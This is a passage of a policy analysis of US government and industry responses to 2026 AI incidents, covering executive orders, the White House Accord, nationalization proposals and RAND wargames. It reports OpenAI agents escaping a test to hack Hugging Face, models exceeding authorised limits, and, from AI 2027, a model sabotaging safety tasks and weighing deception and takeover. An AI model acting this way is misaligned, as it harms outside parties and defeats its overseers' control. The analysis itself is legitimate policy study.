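OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended, and that delay is more worrying than the damage. A developer can't stop agents it doesn't know have escaped, so if these agents had been able to copy themselves elsewhere, they would have had a week to do it.

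### The order of June 2026

The government had acted on AI and hacking before any of these incidents became public. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was at the time restricting its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies.

The order has three parts, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). It strengthens cyber defences for federal systems and critical infrastructure, sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, and tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing law, including against people who use AI agents to access data for a criminal purpose. Under the voluntary arrangement, officials could see a new model up to 30 days before its wider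 release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), points out that the order expressly rules out any intention to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the version he signed. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it with reservations.

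Even if every lab had taken part, the order would probably not have prevented the July attack. Its review covers models close to release, but OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own tests. Its criminal provisions apply to people with a criminal purpose, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Inquiries, and Trump's refusal of new rules

In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, the FTC began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

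By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for regulation and for independent tests before release. Trump refused, calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Earlier in September, he had said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Vice President JD Vance was milder, saying the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

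The government already had a small body that could have done more, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that some companies submit voluntarily. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the center and now works at Transluce, told the Associated Press that the labs wanted to set their own audit criteria and choose their own auditors, and were not asking for more oversight from the center.

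### The White House Accord

The labs largely got this on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord's title uses "super intelligence" loosely, as the administration does. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order issued the same day required agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

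The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use, especially for abilities related to hacking and to biological or chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
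- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking is evidently a response to the incidents. The structure resembles what Amodei proposed two and a half weeks earlier, when he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In John Kingdon's terms, the labs were the policy entrepreneurs who had a solution ready when the White House needed one.

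The Accord provides no funding and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no government auditor and no common method of testing, although the companies say they will meet to agree on standards. Because a company could withdraw all four promises at any time, the Accord contains no safety provisions in the strict sense. It does leave room for a law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops.

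The external audit is potentially the most useful layer, but its value depends on what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad report. Andrew Strait, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing AI systems like those for restaurants or aircraft. A company that pays its own auditor and helps write the standard is unlikely to fail unless it is unusually strict with itself.

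### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

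Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of the Force's membership and charter, drawing on other media reports. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside. Neither of these two accounts mentions a budget.

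The Force is supposed to examine risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as the risk of biological attack. Its report should also cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. If the period began with his announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

One question in the charter, for now only a topic for the report, is whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a duty would be a real safety provision. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both been required to report the July attack at once, officials could have compared the two accounts and perhaps found the source sooner.

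Clayton expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue, citing how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Those agencies can punish the firms they supervise as well as talk to them, a power the Force does not have over AI labs. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity.

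Neither the Accord nor the Force builds AI, and neither lets officials tell a lab what to train, when to stop or whether to release a model. Both count as coordination on the scale from procurement to a centralised project. The Force brings the Pentagon, the intelligence services and the FTC together under one chairman. A later president, or a frightened one, might find that useful, though many other committees could be useful in the same way.

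The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to the attorney general, Todd Blanche. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its job is to protect US AI technology from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. The task force focuses on people who misuse AI, although the agents themselves had done the hacking that summer.

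### The December meeting

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and set dates for parts of the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
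| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check. For example, in January anyone will be able to ask which of the six companies have hired an auditor. But a company that misses a date faces no penalty, and "aim" is a weak commitment to something as easy to arrange as a meeting of a few board members.

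The officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The White House said these discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". However, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the government, again relying on persuasion, was urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, as were eight large technology companies. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

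### The labs slow themselves down

The labs' own pauses went further than anything the government asked for. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models used tools. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. The interruption was short, and by early December Mowshowitz was reviewing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

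In his first essay, Amodei argued for a broader slowdown because AI was now speeding up AI development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and that the damage was small only because their abilities were limited. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

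That would be a rogue AI outbreak. His dates run from March to September 2027, so the forecast can soon be tested. It is one executive's guess, and it combines two uncertain claims, that the agents' abilities will keep growing at the recent pace and that their willingness to attack will not decrease. The second is especially doubtful because every lab had reason to work on that problem over the summer.

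Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone, but Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

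Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but asked why the man in the lead should set the pace. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. Stosz said that many evaluators would like to work inside the labs, but that nobody had made clear what an "embedded evaluator" could investigate or whether one would stay independent.

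### From promises to a proposed law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, turned to legislation and set out five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describe them in detail. Comparing these principles with what the companies have promised or done on their own shows how far the Accord is from a law.

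| Principle | What the law would require | What companies have promised or done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a lab trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before release | Monitoring during training and use, under the Accord |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with power to block an unsafe model | An external auditor without that power, under the Accord |
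| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of it |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor | Anthropic waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | Regulators could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards lag behind its abilities | Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks |

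The power to block a model matters most. It would give AI the kind of regulator that Operation Warp Speed had in the FDA, and it would do much of what Hastings-Woodhouse's oversight board was meant to do inside a state project. The government could have this power without owning a lab or making AGI a goal. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits.

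Anthropic's own delay is harder to judge. The company moved the start of training from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and says it shifted more than 100 employees to safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The post concedes that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something.

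Others thought the law itself would be too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked most of the essay but criticized Anthropic's record. He said the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe were imminent. He proposed writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

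### Regulatory capture

Sacks rejects all calls for a slowdown and attributes them to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening the public to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules in its own favour. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, made a similar argument to the Associated Press in September 2026. He said smaller competitors will find it harder to raise money and get computing power if investors and chipmakers come to see the largest labs as the safest.

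Campaigners for stricter rules use the same term for a different danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies where AI is heading, fear that companies would carry on as before, but with "a stamp of approval". They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one by one will fail.

The October draft is decent evidence for the charge of capture, since it would have replaced stricter rules with looser ones. Amodei's five principles fit the charge less well, because they would spare a small start-up that trains no frontier models most of the burden, while letting a regulator stop Anthropic's main product. Even so, a company may sincerely want rules and still try to write them. Sacks's objection is a reason to have somebody else write the rules, but a poor argument for having none,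 because having no rules also suits large companies.

### A ban, and the new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence. Companies that violated it could be broken up, and their executives could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

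The bill would give the state more power over frontier AI than any other measure of 2026, but only the power to prevent. Its main weakness is how it defines the AI it bans. TechRadar describes the ban as covering AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. That is a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and a court would have to decide which functions count and how to measure them. A US ban would also not bind foreign developers. OpenAI prefers a limit that rises as safety methods improve, which would avoid a permanent ban but leave open who decides whether the methods are good enough.

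Except for the demands for public ownership of AI companies, these proposals would all check, slow or stop the labs. None would have the government build frontier AI itself.

The November midterm elections improved the prospects of such bills, but none is likely to pass soon. Sanders plans to reintroduce his when the new Congress meets in January, and Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the technology companies' dealings with Trump. Democrats will then be able to hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in both houses. Any bill Trump signs would probably have to resemble what he has already endorsed, such as the audits in the Accord, or a duty to report breaches if the Force recommends one.

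## Calls in 2026 for public ownership of AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump proposed public stakes in AI companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. Writers also called for public ownership after the attack, and some of them cited the danger from AI itself. Public ownership would go further than the audits and waiting periods that Congress was discussing by the end of the year, because the state would own part or all of the labs.

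### Proposals before the attack

AI executives were already discussing nationalization in March. Palantir CEO Alex Karp warned his peers that nationalization would follow if they took people's office jobs and refused to help the military, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Altman said it might be better if the government built AGI, though he thought this unlikely.

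In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in The New York Times around the start of June, Sanders argued that the public should share the wealth from AI because companies had built it from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. He also wanted the public to help decide how the technology develops. He mentioned a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could one day function independently, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Sanders made this danger argument about six weeks before the attack, but gave it much less space than the argument about wealth.

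He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. The bill would require large AI companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of their equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but their percentage stakes would halve. The rule covers every class of share, so the government would also hold half of any special voting shares. It could block decisions but could not force them through if all the other shareholders objected.

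The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half the number used to train GPT-4. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI work first. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000.

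A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and choose its directors. The commission would have to promote public safety, and one seat would go to a representative of public safety or national security. Directors could put safety ahead of profit without being liable to shareholders. Unlike the promises in the White House Accord, these are safety provisions in the strict sense, but they do not set tests for models or limit what a company may train.

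Roll Call (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress but noted that the general idea had supporters in the industry and on both sides of politics. One supporter was Trump, who said on 10 June that he would meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public. He also said of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes that remark with alarm. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, to ease political pressure.

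Trump's approach needed no new law, because the government would get its shares by negotiation, as it had with the chipmaker Intel. But it had no reported safety provision, and 5% of the votes would rarely be enough to block a company's decision. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick described it as a president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Fortune (2026) called a stake in these companies "a bailout in a blazer", noting that most of them were losing money.

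### Proposals after the attack

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argued in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that states should control and own AI because governments do not let private companies own nuclear weapons. He wrote in early August, days after Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins. He cited Amodei's comparison of the most powerful AI with nuclear material, and the attacks by AI agents on companies that had never agreed to take part in a test.

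Daalder admitted he had no tidy solution. His one concrete suggestion was that Anthropic's owners sell the company to the European Union, whose commitment to regulation would serve as the safeguard. But OpenAI and Google would remain private competitors, and Washington would probably block a sale to a foreign buyer. In June the Commerce Department had already cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan source. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut out everyone. One of Daalder's readers objected that nuclear controls rely on scarce material and visible factories, whereas anyone can copy a model.

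Other writers still thought a financial crash was the most likely occasion for a takeover. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders agreed with Senator Sanders that concentrated power was AI's most urgent risk but rejected his remedy, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* on Schneier on Security. By 23 August, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) had moved closer to supporting public ownership, but their condition was that investors turn away from the two companies, not that the companies' agents escape again.

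On 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman made the most radical demand, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He called AI a weapon of mass destruction that threatened people's jobs, freedom and lives, and cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also attacked a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. When readers took the column for a call to bail the companies out, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to nationalize the companies.

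Ackerman had set out the legal plan in November 2025, eight months before the attack, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He predicted that AI companies would eventually need a bailout, and that the government could then use the Act to set contract prices just short of confiscation. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry during a labour dispute in 1952, and that the Act's requisition power had lapsed. He hoped that Congress would restore that power and that judges would defer to claims of national security, as they had often done since 2001. Without those changes, the Act would probably not support an uncompensated takeover.

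In November, Kim Sung-jae, who teaches business at Furman University in South Carolina, offered a milder model in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933, is a federal corporation that owns dams and power plants. Kim described proposals for government to take a larger role in managing computing power, electricity and data, along with AI models for nuclear fusion, code-breaking and defence. His reasons were mainly the power of private companies and lost jobs, though he also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents. One safeguard would be a "golden share", which would let the government veto company decisions that threaten public safety.

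The TVA is a better precedent for building public data centres than for taking over private ones. Kim recalls that in 1921 Henry Ford tried to acquire the government's factories and lease its dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, but Congress refused. The government already owned the site, so it did not have to take anything from Ford.

### What the incidents changed

| Date | Proposal | Main reasons | Legal means | Safety provision |
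|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, before the attack | Sanders's 50% stake | Shared wealth, democratic control | Tax paid in shares | Commission with a duty to promote public safety |
| June to early July, before the attack | Trump's "partnership", OpenAI's 5% offer | Shared wealth, political pressure | Negotiated deals | None reported |
| Early August, after the attack | Daalder's sale to the EU | Danger from the systems | Voluntary purchase | European regulation |
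| 30 October, after the attack | Ackerman's confiscation | Jobs, freedom, danger to life | Defense Production Act | Public ownership itself |
| November, after the attack | Kim's TVA for AI | Private power, jobs | New public authority | Golden shares with a safety veto |

The incidents gave supporters of public ownership another reason to call for it but do not seem to have created much new demand for it. Only Daalder built his case on them. Ackerman's plan predated the incidents, and even the argument that the labs' technology was too dangerous for private hands had appeared in June, when Gizmodo wished that Sanders had called for full nationalization.

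The incidents did more to build support for regulation than for public ownership. Sanders himself turned to a ban on superintelligence in September. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for an agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown, as Freedom Bunker reports. Leading senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models. These measures would all let the government stop a lab without owning it.

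In his August essay *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expected the incidents to bring state control through security policy. He pointed to limits on who could use the best models and to the growing influence of intelligence agencies, and warned that such steps could concentrate power even if nobody intended it. Two months later, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which fits Leicht's forecast better than it fits any of the ownership plans.

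### Altman's joint laboratory

In October Altman described three ways the race for superintelligence could end. Some outlets call his remarks a memo, but Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) says he made them at a staff meeting in the week of 13 October. All the accounts come from a report in The Information, which relied on people familiar with the discussion.

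Altman reportedly favoured a global authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. His other acceptable outcome was a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. He called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In the outcome he called "terrible", a single company would build self-improving AI and then shut its rivals out of the chip supply.

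Like a centralised project, the joint laboratory would merge the leading labs, but no single government would command it. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes an international consortium that would supply its models to the participating nations. A national project would keep its best models from other countries because it would aim to get ahead of them. The laboratory is meant to remove the reason to race, but it could do so only if the main rivals joined. If China stayed out, Beijing would see the laboratory as much like an American project with allies.

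HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局* notes that a merged laboratory would hold enormous power, which is also the problem with a single national project. Sharing control among governments might reduce the danger of a coup in any one country, but the members would have to agree on who could halt a training run. Altman wrote in September that no single country or lab should gain outsized power, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. This differs from his remark in March about a government project. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind, so the company is still racing for now. It plans to decide within a year which outcome to support.

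### The case against state ownership

Adam Thierer made the free-market case against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 8 June. He rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms, technical methods and uses to support. Companies would then compete for political favour, and the market would become a regulated monopoly. He prefers broad taxes and general rules.

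David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization while Trump was hinting that he liked the idea (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). In November he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department to approve models and use it to build a "surveillance and censorship state". He was talking about regulation, but his underlying fear that corporate and government power would merge applies even more to ownership, because an official on a company's board can vote for changes to a chatbot that a regulator would have to request.

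The law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that taking half of a company's stock violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders drafted the measure as a tax, perhaps to avoid this problem, and a court would have to decide whether it counts as one.

Supporters have answered some of these points. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that executives who predict enormous job losses from their own products can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company and reserves a commission seat for a privacy expert. These provisions address the worry about bailouts better than the one about political control, since the other commissioners could easily outvote a single privacy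 expert.

Thierer's point about innovation is strong against plans to share wealth, because a slower industry would have less wealth to share. The $200 million threshold strengthens it, since a growing company would lose half its equity on reaching that size. The point is less persuasive to people who fear the technology and want it to develop more slowly, but a regulator with the power to block models could also slow it down. Some socialists also doubt that public ownership would help. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour and that changing the owner would not alter this.

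### Taking over to restrain and taking over to speed up

A government might take over a lab to stop it from building something dangerous, or to build the same thing before a rival does. Public shares would provide the votes for either purpose. If a half-public company wanted to start its largest training run, directors who feared losing control of AI could vote to wait for better safeguards, while directors who feared China could vote to start at once and move computing power from safety research to the run.

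Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his bill would not guarantee that. The commission would have to weigh public safety against other goals, including financial solvency, and the bill does not rank them. The president would choose commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, so a Congress that wanted an AI race could fill the seats with people who agreed. The annual payments would also depend on the fund's market value. If the commission voted for a long pause and share prices fell, households would get smaller payments and complain to politicians.

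The Defense Production Act is even more flexible. The USCC wanted to use it to give an AGI program first claim on chips, and Ackerman wants to use it to take the industry away from its owners. The Act suits acceleration better, because the government cannot use a priority order to make a lab stop training. A president who wanted to restrain the labs could try to allocate scarce chips to other users, though the companies would probably challenge that in court.

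A law meant only to restrain AI companies would give the state little more than a veto. The golden share that Kim describes comes close to this, since a government could use it to block a training run but not to order one.

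## Exercises and scenarios in which AI systems go rogue

No rogue AI outbreak has happened, so nobody has seen how a government would respond to one. The closest evidence comes from games in which officials act out the crisis, fiction that describes it month by month, and AI companies' own rehearsals. These show which responses people think of and which powers they find they lack. They don't predict behaviour, because players lose nothing if they make a bad decision and the designer controls what happens next.

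### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" games

In spring 2025 RAND began testing how US officials might handle uncontrolled AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the game "Robot Insurgency", which 50 people played over two months. The game is part of a series, Day After AGI, whose designers expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises.

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a national security crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

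| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The officials came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and some had been deputy secretaries. But analysts outnumbered them by about two to one overall, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. Smith and colleagues don't compare the officials with the analysts, so their findings are as much about what policy researchers would do as what officials would do.

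The game begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond. Their options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states.

The second half is set a week later, after investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate. This rogue AI outbreak is far more destructive than any real incident of 2026.

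### What the players chose and could not decide

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would have considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first days could have made the best response impossible.

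They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. The government could strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Every group considered shutting down vulnerable machines, but players doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, and two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems this might cause.

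In the second half, every group wanted to attack the agents, but nobody knew the best way to do it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would need to coordinate a response.

Two groups debated what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves, while others feared that people would wreck machines the country needed for its recovery.

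Smith and colleagues report no proposal for a state AI program in any of the games. The players did want the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and trace its owner. Many pointed out that most of the necessary talent works at private companies, so the government might need to partner with the labs. Others suggested a capability inside government but were unsure what form it should take.

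At least some players in every group also argued that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI. They wanted plans to develop and deploy defensive AI quickly, and to continue AI research during a cyberattack. This was the closest the games came to a state program. It suggests an outbreak could create demand for more AI, but better cyber defence needn't involve building AGI or merging the labs.

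The design of these games made it unlikely that players would propose a megaproject. Players discussed courses of action that their fictional staff had prepared, and the crisis covered only a week, while a megaproject would take years. Everyone played a member of the Principals Committee, so nobody represented the labs or Congress, which might refuse to cooperate or to fund the program. The designers also told players to assume that politics and technology had changed little since 2025. The absence of a megaproject from these games is therefore weak evidence that officials would reject one.

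The game also settled the question of blame after a week. Real investigators might take longer, or the public might not believe them. The designers emphasised loss of control because they considered the risk potentially very large. RAND funded the game partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and other donors, several of whom also fund work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

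Other games in RAND's series have dealt with different threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report with the same main title, describes ten games with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar games with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. A government had backed FlowGPT's development, so state support for AI contributed to the crisis.

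### The leaked memo in *AI 2027*

The best-known fictional account, *AI 2027*, gives the government a much larger role. It follows an invented American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and intended it as a forecast rather than a recommendation. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025.

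By August 2027 in the story, the White House has a plan in case China threatens the American lead. It would use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's domestic competitors and give them to OpenBrain. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. They worry mainly that it might escape and ally with a foreign adversary, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for its data centres.

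The following month, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing AI research at about 50 times human speed. An older model discovers that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when random noise disrupts its workings, which suggests that it has been sabotaging those tasks. Other tests show it thinking about deception and AI takeover at suspicious moments. Safety researchers write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand the problem. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

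In October a whistleblower gives the memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already worried about job losses and OpenBrain's growing power, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

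The crisis in AI 2027 begins with a newspaper article about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Agent-4 never leaves its data centre, so this is neither a containment breach nor an outbreak. AI 2027 argues that an AI in Agent-4's position would gain more by staying, because it expects to design its own successor, but acknowledges that this could be wrong. The crisis still comes close to being a focusing event, because the public and most policymakers learn of the danger at the same time. Without the whistleblower, the problem might have remained known only inside the company until it was too late to act.

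### Two endings

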